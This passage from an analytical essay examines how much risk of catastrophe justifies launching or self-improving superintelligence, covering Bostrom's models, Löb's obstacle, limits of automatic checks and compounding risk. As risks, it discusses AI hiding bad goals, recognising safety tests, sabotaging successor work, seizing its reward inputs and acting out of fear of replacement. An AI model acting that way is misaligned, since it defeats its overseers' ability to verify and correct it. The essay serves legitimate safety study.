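The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. The cut-off is then

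x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

The table applies this formula to several possible results of success, starting from 40 years without superintelligence.

| Life expectancy after success | Break-even risk if life is equally good | Break-even risk if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 41 years | 2% | 51% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 100 years | 60% | 80% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

If success adds only 20 years to each life, perhaps because ageing is very hard to stop, the cut-off falls to 33 per cent. A limit of 2 per cent would be right if success added about ten months and changed nothing else.

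The formula gives immediate death a value of zero, but failure could be better or worse than that. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. In that case, people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment, plausibly up to 100 per cent on his assumptions. But failure might also leave people alive in lasting misery. If that misery were as bad as success is good, the cut-off would fall from 97 to about 49 per cent.

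Bostrom warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he has told critics that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97 per cent risk is "acceptable". It shows only that, on its stated assumptions, launching below that risk would raise life expectancy. The distinction is easy to miss because he headed his own tables of cut-offs "Acceptable AI-risk".

A second warning is that the model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Bostrom notes that this follows because x can also stand for the share of the population that dies. Most of us would find the second bargain monstrous, though it is arguably the better of the two, because the survivors could have children and humanity would continue. He replies that deliberately killing people may be different from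 letting a technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that life expectancy alone can't settle what is acceptable.

The formula also counts every extra year of life equally, so anyone should have no objection to a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. Bostrom accepts that few people would agree to this. In later versions of the model he lets each additional year count for less than the one before, using a typical rate of decline from health economics. At that rate, a person would still accept a 40 per cent risk of immediate death to double their remaining life, which seems far too high for most people.

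Readers can use the same method to find their own limit. Someone who would accept at most a 10 per cent risk of immediate death to double their remaining life should accept at most about 42 per cent for 1,400 years. If they would accept only 1 per cent for the doubling, their limit for 1,400 years should be about 5 per cent. A modest change in attitude to risk can therefore bring the limit far below 97 per cent.

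### When waiting is possible

"Now or never" is a false choice if people can launch later, once safety research has reduced the risk. Bostrom's next model allows for this. The risk of a launch starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r, so a launch after t years has a risk of p₀e^(−rt). Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

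and if this comes out below zero, it is best to launch at once. Substituting t* into the expression for the risk gives the level at which people should stop waiting:

acceptable risk = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety research achieves nothing, r is zero and the formula gives 97 per cent again. That figure is therefore correct only if waiting is useless. The next table shows what happens when waiting helps, for a system that would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if people launched it today.

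| Fall in risk each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

The waits are longest in the middle of the table, because when progress is very slow, people would die of old age during the wait for little gain in safety, and when it's very fast, a short delay is enough. But the acceptable risk falls with every row, and by the last it is below Aaronson's 2 per cent, even though the model still counts only the lifespans of people alive today.

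The best time also depends on how much people care about the distant future. Economists often use a discount rate, which counts each year of life as worth slightly less than the year before. Most of the 1,400 years that could be gained lie far in the future, so discounting reduces their value much more than that of the 40 years at stake. A rate of 3 per cent, which Bostrom calls medium, lowers the "now or never" cut-off from 97 to 44 per cent. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the same rate lowers the acceptable risk from 19 to 15 per cent.

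Discounting can have the opposite effect if life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the good years to begin. If those years are ten times as good as present ones, and risk again falls by 10 per cent a year, a 3 per cent discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 19 to 32 per cent. So two impatient people could draw opposite conclusions because one expects a longer life and the other a better one.

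Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself, run it under restrictions and use its abilities in their own work. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For self-improvement, the pause would come after people have a system able to design its successor and before they let it do so. However, the plan depends on the expected burst of progress. A system with bad goals might hide them from the researchers or give them poor help, and the pause would then improve safety much less than he assumes.

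He also models safety tests during the pause. The decision-makers think the risk from their system could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes each test nine times in ten, one with a 20 per cent risk eight times in ten, and one with a 95 per cent risk once in 20. A few passes are good evidence against a 95 per cent risk but hardly help to distinguish 10 per cent from 20. With such tests, the best approach is to keep updating the estimate of the risk and launch when it is low enough, rather than fix a date in advance. This works only if the decision-makers are willing to delay after a failure, and it works less well if a dangerous system can recognise the tests.

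Different people would want to launch at different times. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives an acceptable risk of 65 per cent for someone with five years to live and 13 per cent for someone with 60 years. Bostrom adds that poor or miserable people have less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. He admits that concern for others complicates this. An old man may want to wait for the sake of his granddaughter, who may want an earlier launch so that he lives to benefit from it.

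### Counting people who don't yet exist

Bostrom's 2026 models count only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts the lives of future people. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was struck by the restriction because Bostrom had done much to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. He suspects that it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom has said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though he thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. He didn't hide the assumption, since his paper's title mentions "Existing People", but a policymaker who remembers only the surgery comparison could easily miss how much the conclusion depends on it.

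The impersonal view can favour much longer delays. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it makes an existential catastrophe less likely. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years if it survives the next few centuries. Raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would then be worth 1 per cent of a billion years, or ten million years of flourishing, whereas a century's delay would lose only 100 years. Nearly everyone now alive would die during that century, which is why the delay is so bad on the person-affecting view.

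Even so, it doesn't follow that humanity should wait until the risk is practically zero, because it could destroy itself in the meantime. A timing model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom summarises, weighs the danger of staying in the present state against the danger of the launch. Suppose that humanity has a constant yearly chance λ of going extinct without superintelligence, and that a successful launch removes this danger. The aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives until the launch and that the launch goes well. The best time comes when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as humanity's chance of surviving falls during that year. If the launch risk declines at a rate r, people should launch once it reaches

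acceptable risk = λ/(λ + r)

This formula is almost the same as the previous one, but it replaces a person's yearly chance of dying, about 2.5 per cent, with humanity's yearly chance of extinction, which is presumably much smaller. If that chance is 0.1 per cent and the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the acceptable risk is about 1 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in the person-affecting model at the same rate of progress. Most of the disagreement between the two moral views results from which of these rates we use in the formula.

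But λ is very uncertain, and a higher value makes a much higher launch risk acceptable. At a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, the acceptable launch risk is about 9 per cent. Someone who fears engineered pandemics and nuclear war may therefore want to launch sooner for the sake of future generations. It also matters whether λ stays constant. Bostrom cites Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build devastating weapons but too poor to spend heavily on protection. If so, faster growth could shorten the dangerous period, even if it raises the risk for a while.

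The model also shows how good safety research could backfire. A government that fears its own destruction in a war faces a higher yearly danger than humanity as a whole, so it might launch at a risk as high as 9 per cent when humanity's limit is 1 per cent. If researchers then publish a technique that reduces the launch risk from 15 to 8 per cent, a government that would have waited will launch instead, at eight times humanity's limit.

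### Money and years of life

The gains considered so far have mostly been extra years of life. AI companies and governments talk at least as much about economic growth, which justifies much less risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) modelled an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a yearly extinction risk of δ for as long as people use it. They can stop using it at any time and keep what they have gained.

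When to stop using the AI depends on how much people value their lives compared with their spending. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about 250,000 dollars, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Using the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a risk δ of extinction, which would take away every year to come. In his model, it's worth continuing until a year of life is worth 10%/δ years of consumption, up from 6 at the start. If δ is 1 per cent, the stopping point is 10.

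How soon people reach the target depends on how quickly extra money comes to matter less to them as they get richer. Under one common assumption, logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption is equally good. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that people should keep using the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich. By then the total risk of extinction has reached about 33 per cent (1 − e^(−0.4)).

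Under other common assumptions, the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer, so they should be far more cautious. Economists describe how fast it falls with γ, which equals 1 in the logarithmic case. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and the total risk is 4 per cent. If γ is 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years, at a total risk of 2 per cent. Jones points out that even infinite wealth wouldn't change this much, because when γ is above 1 there is a limit to how good money can make a life. With his numbers for γ = 2, an average American life is already six sevenths of the way to that limit. A single gamble that offered everyone infinite wealth would therefore justify at most a one in seven risk of extinction, or about 14 per cent.

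These results are also very sensitive to the yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the target falls to 5, which is below the present value of 6, so people should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls both risk levels "completely made up". If nobody can tell a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, someone with logarithmic utility can't tell whether to accept a total risk of one in three or none.

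The caution disappears if AI also helps people to live longer. Extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does, and Jones notes that they are "in the same units" as the lives at risk. He finds that lower mortality can make large existential risks worth taking even for people who hardly discount the future. This explains much of the difference between his 2 to 4 per cent and Bostrom's 97. A company that wants to justify a serious risk by its benefits should therefore explain how its system would save or extend lives. Economic growth isn't enough to justify such a risk, at least for people who are already well off. Very poor people gain far more from extra income, and Jones expects them to accept greater risks for it.

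### What risk people say they would accept

None of these models uses survey data on how much risk from AI the public would accept. Pollsters have asked people how likely they think it is that AI will cause human extinction, but someone can consider extinction unlikely and still find the risk intolerable. Häggström predicts that if you asked average people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for a life of 1,000 years, they would find the question absurd and wouldn't name even 1 per cent. He doesn't test the prediction, but it's a fair challenge to a model that treats human welfare as a sum of years. Many people also want humanity to continue, or want their children to grow up in a world they recognise, and the model gives these wishes no weight. Häggström also complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss whether anyone has consented to the risk.

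The existing evidence concerns much smaller risks. The figure of 250,000 dollars for a year of life comes from estimates that value the whole life of a typical 40-year-old American at around ten million dollars. At that value, such a person would take a one in 10,000 risk of death for about 1,000 dollars. Very few people would take a 97 per cent risk for 9.7 million dollars, even though the rate is the same. Someone who takes a small risk for money will almost certainly live to spend it. Choices about tiny risks are therefore weak evidence about the enormous ones in some of these calculations.

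In a study that comes closer to the question, hospital patients aged 80 and over considered how much of a remaining year of life they would exchange for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. Bostrom reasonably cites this to show that old people value their remaining time. But the answers also imply that this majority valued a year in excellent health at most about 9 per cent more than a year in their present condition. In several of Bostrom's models, by contrast, life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today. The comparison isn't exact, because a superintelligence might offer much more than good health, but people who wouldn't give up five weeks for excellent health might also refuse to risk their lives for a better world.

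A useful survey would have to specify what respondents could gain, whether waiting would make the system safer, and whether humanity would continue if they died. Without those details, two people who both answer "5 per cent" may be accepting different gambles.

### Which disagreements are about values

Even if everyone knew exactly what AI would do, people would still disagree about whether the lives of future generations count, how much less a distant year is worth than the present one, and whether a gamble that could kill everyone is worse than many separate gambles with the same expected number of deaths. Experiments can't answer these questions. A political process may reach a decision, but one person shouldn't impose their Faust parameter on everyone else.

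Other assumptions concern facts that nobody knows yet, including how much longer people would live with superintelligence, how likely humanity is to destroy itself without it, and how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Learning these facts could bring people with opposed values much closer to agreement. Suppose doctors discovered, without superintelligence, a treatment that cut the death rate by 90 per cent. People could then wait much longer before launching superintelligence. If the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the treatment would lower the acceptable risk for those alive today from 19 per cent to under 2 per cent, close to the 1 per cent that Binder's model gave for the sake of future generations.

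On either view, the acceptable risk depends on the rate of safety progress. If waiting brings no progress, the person-affecting formula gives 97 per cent. Binder's gives 100 per cent, because humanity will eventually go extinct if it faces a constant danger, so any chance of escape is better than none. If the launch risk halves every year, the person-affecting formula gives about 3 per cent and Binder's gives about 0.1 per cent. Bostrom doesn't estimate the true rate of progress, and deliberately includes some extreme values to show the full range of results.

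A limit of a few per cent is at least easier to apply than Compton's three in a million, because a small chance that the safety case is flawed barely affects it. A developer could also check its reasoning for consistency. Suppose a company believes its new model has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone if it starts to improve itself today, and that another year of safety work would halve that risk. Bostrom's formula implies that the company should wait until the risk falls to about 3 per cent, which would take a little over a year and a half, even if it cares only about people now alive.

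## Proof as the bar: the Gödel machine and tiling agents

Many of the limits that people derive from AI's benefits allow a risk of a few per cent or more. Some researchers have proposed a much stricter standard, under which an AI system may change itself only once somebody, possibly the system itself, has proved that the change is good. This standard doesn't specify a probability, because a proof is either valid or not. But even a valid proof depends on its assumptions, and most of the doubt about whether a system is benevolent concerns those assumptions.

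### How the Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with one routine that deals with the outside world, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. The designer also gives it axioms, which are statements that it takes as true without proof. These describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the costs of its operations, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. One further axiom defines the utility function, the measure of success that the machine tries to maximise. In Schmidhuber's main example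 this is the total reward r that the machine can expect from the present step t until the end of its life at step T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher then tries out possible rewrites, looking for one about which it can prove that

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

When it finds such a proof in time, the machine makes the switch. The new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

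The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of all the better rewrites the machine might find later, so the machine can't prove the inequality for a small gain if waiting would bring a larger one. The left-hand side includes everything the new program will do, so a single proof also covers the later modifications that follow from this one. Developers of present-day systems have no proof like this. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system changes the mechanism by which it improves itself, earlier verification results may no longer hold.

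Schmidhuber's theorem holds for any formally specified utility function, good or bad, provided the axioms are consistent. In one of his examples, the machine earns the most reward by pressing a lever forever. A short proof could show that it should abandon a slow set-up phase and start pressing. The proof would be valid, but the result would be useless to anyone who wanted the machine to do something else. Another of his sample axioms adds three points of reward whenever two particular input bits both read 1. If the axioms allow the machine to control those bits, it might be able to prove that seizing control of them is an improvement.

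The axioms about the environment can also be false. If the designer wrongly assumes that people can always switch the machine off, the machine could correctly derive a conclusion that is false in the real world. Schmidhuber allows the axioms to describe a set of possible environments instead of a single one, which makes them safer, but the set still has to include the real environment.

The machine also has to ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because he thinks people couldn't do much better where no such proof exists. That seems hasty, since engineers constantly adopt changes they have tested but couldn't prove useful, and most progress in AI has come this way.

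### A guarantee for a billion modifications

Schmidhuber mainly wanted to build an optimal problem solver. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted similar assurance that an AI would be safe. His book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) didn't yet make proof the standard. He wanted an AI to treat its programmers' statements about its goals as fallible evidence, so that it could correct their mistakes, and he asked designers to assume the conditions that make safety hardest, such as very fast self-improvement. In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, he distinguished technical failure, in which the code doesn't work as its designers think, from philosophical failure, in which the code works as intended but the designers chose the wrong thing to build. A proof about the code can protect people only from technical failure.

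Yudkowsky set out the strictest version of his standard in a December 2008 blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*. He wrote that a Friendly AI should never make a change that might alter its values, and that the techniques behind this guarantee should "allow for a billion sequential self-modifications without losing the guarantee". Even tiny risks would add up over so many changes. He also thought testing could never be enough to show that programmers had passed on the right values. He expected that, by default, an AI would improve itself haphazardly and let its values drift until it became clever enough to lock in whatever values it then had.

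His guarantee covers the criterion by which the AI chooses its actions, not their consequences. One can prove that a chess program always plays the move it rates highest without proving that it will win. Similarly, a proof might show that an AI will always search for actions that serve people, but not that it will find them. The designer then doesn't have to describe the whole world in axioms, but an AI with the right criterion could still make a disastrous mistake.

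### Why an agent can't vouch for its own proofs

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff then examined whether proof could provide such a guarantee. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), they modelled an agent that approves building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest version fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

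Suppose an agent takes an action only if its proof system, T, proves that the action will achieve its goal. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but finds proofs faster. To approve the successor, the agent would have to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
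3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The agent can't establish step 2, because it can rely only on what T proves. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. In other words, T can prove that its own proof of a statement would make the statement true only if T can prove that statement anyway. The agent could still approve a particular action by proving for itself that the action achieves the goal. But then it would have to work out all its successor's decisions in advance, and there would be little point in building a cleverer successor.

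The theorem follows from ordinary rules about proofs and a self-referential sentence. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then P is true", and suppose T can prove that if T proves P, then P is true. The following argument then works inside T. If T proves L, it can also prove that it has done so, since checking a proof is a mechanical task. Together these let T prove P, so by our supposition P is true. This establishes "if T proves L, then P is true", which is L. T has now proved L, so by the same step as before it can prove P.

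Since P could be any statement, a system that trusted all its own proofs in this way could prove everything, including "this successor is safe" and "this successor is not safe". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem once agents can form such sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid it.

People can still trust an AI that reasons with T despite the obstacle, because someone outside the system can assume that T proves only truths, as mathematicians do when they rely on ordinary arithmetic. The difficulty arises when the AI has to approve its successors without outside help, which is what strong recursion means.

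### Partial ways round the obstacle

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can then trust one that uses T₀, an agent that uses T₂ (built from T₁ in the same way) can trust one that uses T₁, and so on. But no agent in this chain can approve a successor whose reasoning is as strong as its own. Each successor is one level weaker than its parent, so an agent that starts at level 1,000 allows only 1,000 generations. A designer could meet Yudkowsky's standard by starting a billion levels up, but the levels would still run out eventually.

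Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions without this decline. The mathematician Nik Weaver describes them in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) as infinite sequences of agents in which each can prove it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a level of deductive power that the designer sets at the start. The constructions show that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out an endless chain of trust, but they are far from a design for a working AI.

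Too much trust causes a different problem. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explain in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that a careless way of avoiding the obstacle can let an agent put off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button, but any day will do. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait. Each later version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. A sound method has to let the agent make obviously safe changes without allowing this endless delay.

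In a 2015 paper, Fallenstein and Soares called the wider problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that we can't predict exactly what someone cleverer than ourselves will do. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent should be able to trust its future self to pursue its goals intelligently without knowing what that future self will do. They noted that existing results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as ones that aim for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one.

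Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results of this kind. In that paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when it had the chance.

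Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy, a rule that fixes its action in every situation it might face. They assume that only the agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it and does equally well, so the agent never has a reason to prefer modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that chooses its whole policy in one enormous calculation never has to trust a later decision.

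More realistic agents decide as they go along and can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose an agent must choose a red or green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 for choosing red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red this time too and get 5 dollars instead of 10. Demski and colleagues can prove that this kind of agent has no reason to modify itself only by assuming that such problems never arise, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They say that such theorems are still far from yielding significant practical advice.

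Even a perfect theorem of this kind would show only that the agent has no reason to change, whether its goals are good or terrible. That could still be very useful. Suppose people were 95 per cent confident that the first system's goals were good and had a proof that every descendant would keep them. Their confidence would stay at 95 per cent instead of falling with each generation. The proof would then replace the confidence bar for the successors, but the original system would still have to meet it.

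### What an automatic check has to miss

Most current experiments in self-improvement use an automatic check, such as a set of tests or a second AI model, to accept or reject each change. An ideal check would accept every real improvement and nothing else. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved that no automatic check can do this if it must always reach a decision and any program can be proposed as a change.

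Their proof constructs a new version of the system that contains a copy of the check and runs that copy on itself. The new version performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. Adding randomness doesn't remove the problem. Keeping the check secret makes such a program harder to construct, but the program still exists.

A check that accepts only changes with a valid proof never approves a false improvement, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real ones. Missing an improvement is the safer error because it wastes an opportunity, while accepting a malevolent successor might be fatal. The result therefore doesn't refute proof as a bar, though it does show a drawback. It also applies only to fully automatic checks, so it doesn't rule out a process in which a person decides.

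Real checks have time limits. Moser and colleagues show that such a check, given a finite list of proposals, can be correct about the score it measures. That score can still mislead. For example, a system might solve all ten tasks in a set correctly, but too slowly for a timed test, so it scores zero. If each update makes it fast on one more task and wrong on another, then after five updates its test score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks it can solve at any speed has fallen from ten to five. The check was right about the test score every time, and nobody was trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss in this example, but nobody knows what the equivalent of a longer time limit would be for benevolence.

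### Nobody can state benevolence formally

Proving that a system is benevolent would require a formal definition of benevolence, and none exists. Philosophers don't agree even on an informal definition of what is good for people. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that English phrases such as "make people happy" can't describe the values of a Friendly AI. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want if people had thought everything through, and act where their wishes agree. This replaces a list of values with a procedure, but someone would still have to define the procedure. The economist Robin Hanson replied that choosing such a procedure still imposes one's own values, and that many people would regard the attempt as an act of war.

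Today's AI models pose an additional difficulty because nobody writes down the goals they acquire in training, whereas the designer of a Gödel machine knows its goal, having written it as an axiom. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless. The researchers had specified the reward exactly, but the AI learned a different goal. In a large model, any such goal is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, so even if we had a perfect definition of benevolence, we couldn't check the model's goal against it.

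One reply is to prove something more modest. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier could show that the probability of harm is below some limit, rather than that harm will never occur. People would have to define only the harms they most want to avoid, not everything good. For self-improvement, a trusted verifier could check each successor before anyone ran it.

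The proposal is still a research programme, and the British government's research agency ARIA has funded work on it. A large part of the difficulty is building the world model. Moser and colleagues list conditions under which an automatic check could calculate exactly how well an AI will do in an environment. There must be finitely many possible actions and observations, computable probabilities for what happens next, computable rewards, and a limit on the AI's computing time at each step. A board game can meet these conditions, and a simplified model of a power grid perhaps could too. Nobody has a comparable model of human society, which a far more capable system could influence in ways we haven't thought of.

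Even a flawless proof would leave some risk, because the specification or the world model might omit something vital. Ord and colleagues made the same point about safety arguments in physics. Defenders of proof can fairly answer that every safety argument depends on assumptions, and that a formal proof at least forces developers to write theirs down for critics to examine.

### Settling for better odds

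In a 2012 paper on open-source AI, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AI. They looked instead for ways to make newly created systems "significantly more likely than not" to be friendly. Their suggestions included teaching an AI ethics through rich interaction with people, giving it a stable system of goals, and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.

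Goertzel and Pitt don't say how favourable the odds must be, but 70 per cent would be a natural reading. That means accepting a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe if every failure is a catastrophe. In Bostrom's timing model, accepting a risk of that size makes sense for people now alive if waiting reduces it by only about 5 per cent a year. If safety research makes faster progress, or if future generations count, 70 per cent is much too low. Goertzel and Pitt may well be right that a guarantee is impossible, but it doesn't follow that people should go ahead as soon as the odds are favourable.

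Their bar is more attractive if failures are usually mild, since an AI that shares most human values might then produce a mostly good world. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a "partially aligned" AI would probably still cause a catastrophe, because an AI might behave well 95 per cent of the time today for many reasons that don't lead to a good future. They accept that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, and that one could in principle design an AI with some tolerance for error.

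It is easy to confuse being 95 per cent confident that an AI is benevolent with being certain that it is 95 per cent benevolent. To show how bad the second could be, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has every human value except a dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. A small omission matters little in a person, who has limited power and lives among others who can object, but a superintelligence could reshape the whole world according to the values it does have.

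But an AI that controlled enormous resources could look after humanity while giving up very little of its other aims, so even slight concern for people might be enough to keep them alive and well. That would depend on the form the concern took, since an AI might care about people in a way they would hate. Yudkowsky and Soares show that a high score for good behaviour doesn't justify confidence about what an AI would do with much more power, though they don't prove that partial alignment is fatal. They also expect the weak systems that researchers can study safely to differ in important ways from the first ones powerful enough to make a mistake irreversible.

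### Would an AI trust its own successor?

Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reasons for doubt as people. A more capable successor with different goals might compete with it for resources or destroy it. He writes about what an AI would "fear" or "want", but says readers can take these words as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

Salib considers several ways an AI trained to make paper clips might try to give its successor the same goals as its own. If it trains the successor on a copy of its own reward function, and that function rewards a system only for the clips it makes itself, the successor becomes a rival. The two could share a single reward function, but training might still give them different goals. The original might value bending metal into clips while the successor learns to value casting them, and each would then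 see the other as wasting metal. Making exact copies would avoid new training, but a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend" would again make each copy a competitor. Faster hardware seems safer to Salib, but building it might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and running much faster could itself change the AI's priorities.

Salib thinks that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning its successors. He thinks each is harder than the one before, since the last two both depend partly on recognising the danger. An AI would then understand the risk before it could improve itself or align its successors. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. He also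 expects AIs to be better than people at agreeing not to race.

The argument is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI would rush to improve itself, but it gives people less protection than it seems to. An AI that learned to align its successors would align them with its own goals. It would then have the assurance that Yudkowsky wanted, but people might still have no idea whether those goals were good. An AI might also accept a low bar for the same reason as Bostrom's dying patient. If it expected its developers to replace it soon, and saw only a 5 per cent chance that the replacement would share its goals, building its own successor would look attractive even with only a 20 per cent chance of success.

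Salib's argument concerns improvements that an AI would choose to make, but companies also make this decision, and they already direct their models to write code for the next generation. If a model had the worries he describes, it might deliberately do this work badly or try to pass its own goals on to the new model. Developers who relied on it to verify its successor would then be relying on a system with a stake in the result.

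## Risk added up over many self-modifications

Yudkowsky asked for proof partly because even tiny risks add up over a billion self-modifications. Developers without a proof still have to choose how much risk to accept at each step, and a risk that looks small for one step can become very large over the whole series. The total risk depends on whether the steps could fail for separate reasons or would all fail for the same one.

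### What a bar for each step allows overall

If every step independently carries the same risk p, the chance that n steps all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone who takes a 2 per cent risk, Aaronson's Faust parameter, 35 times has a 49 per cent chance of surviving. Häggström warns that if AI companies accepted that risk for each new model, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after a few dozen releases.

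The next table gives the total risk for several levels of risk per step.

| Risk at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Even 99.9 per cent confidence in each step leaves only a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 steps all go well. To be 99 per cent confident in the whole series, people would have to keep the risk of each step to about one in 100,000. For Yudkowsky's billion modifications, they would have to keep it to about one in 100 billion.

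It also isn't obvious what counts as a step. If a system edits its own code overnight and its developers review only the version they find in the morning, that could be 1,000 small changes or one large one. Requiring 99.9 per cent confidence in each change would permit a total risk of 63 per cent under the first count and 0.1 per cent under the second. A limit on total risk would be the same under either count.

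Such a limit, or risk budget, also works when the steps are not independent, because the chance that at least one step fails is never greater than the sum of the separate risks. A thousand steps with a risk of one in 100,000 each therefore have at most a 1 per cent chance of any failure.

### When every step depends on the same fact

The total risk may be much lower than the sum of the risks from each step. Suppose that safety depends entirely on whether a training method gives systems good goals that they pass on to their successors, and that we see a 2 per cent chance that it doesn't. Every step goes well if the method works, but the first step is fatal if it fails. The total risk is then 2 per cent whether there is one step or 1,000.

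Success at early steps can even be reassuring. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the method is flawed, and that a flawed method causes a catastrophe half the time at each step while a sound one never does. The first step then carries a risk of 1 per cent. A flawed method would get through five steps only once in 32 tries, so after five good steps the chance that the method is flawed falls to about 0.06 per cent. The total risk over 35 steps stays just under 2 per cent, whereas 35 independent risks of 1 per cent would come to about 30 per cent.

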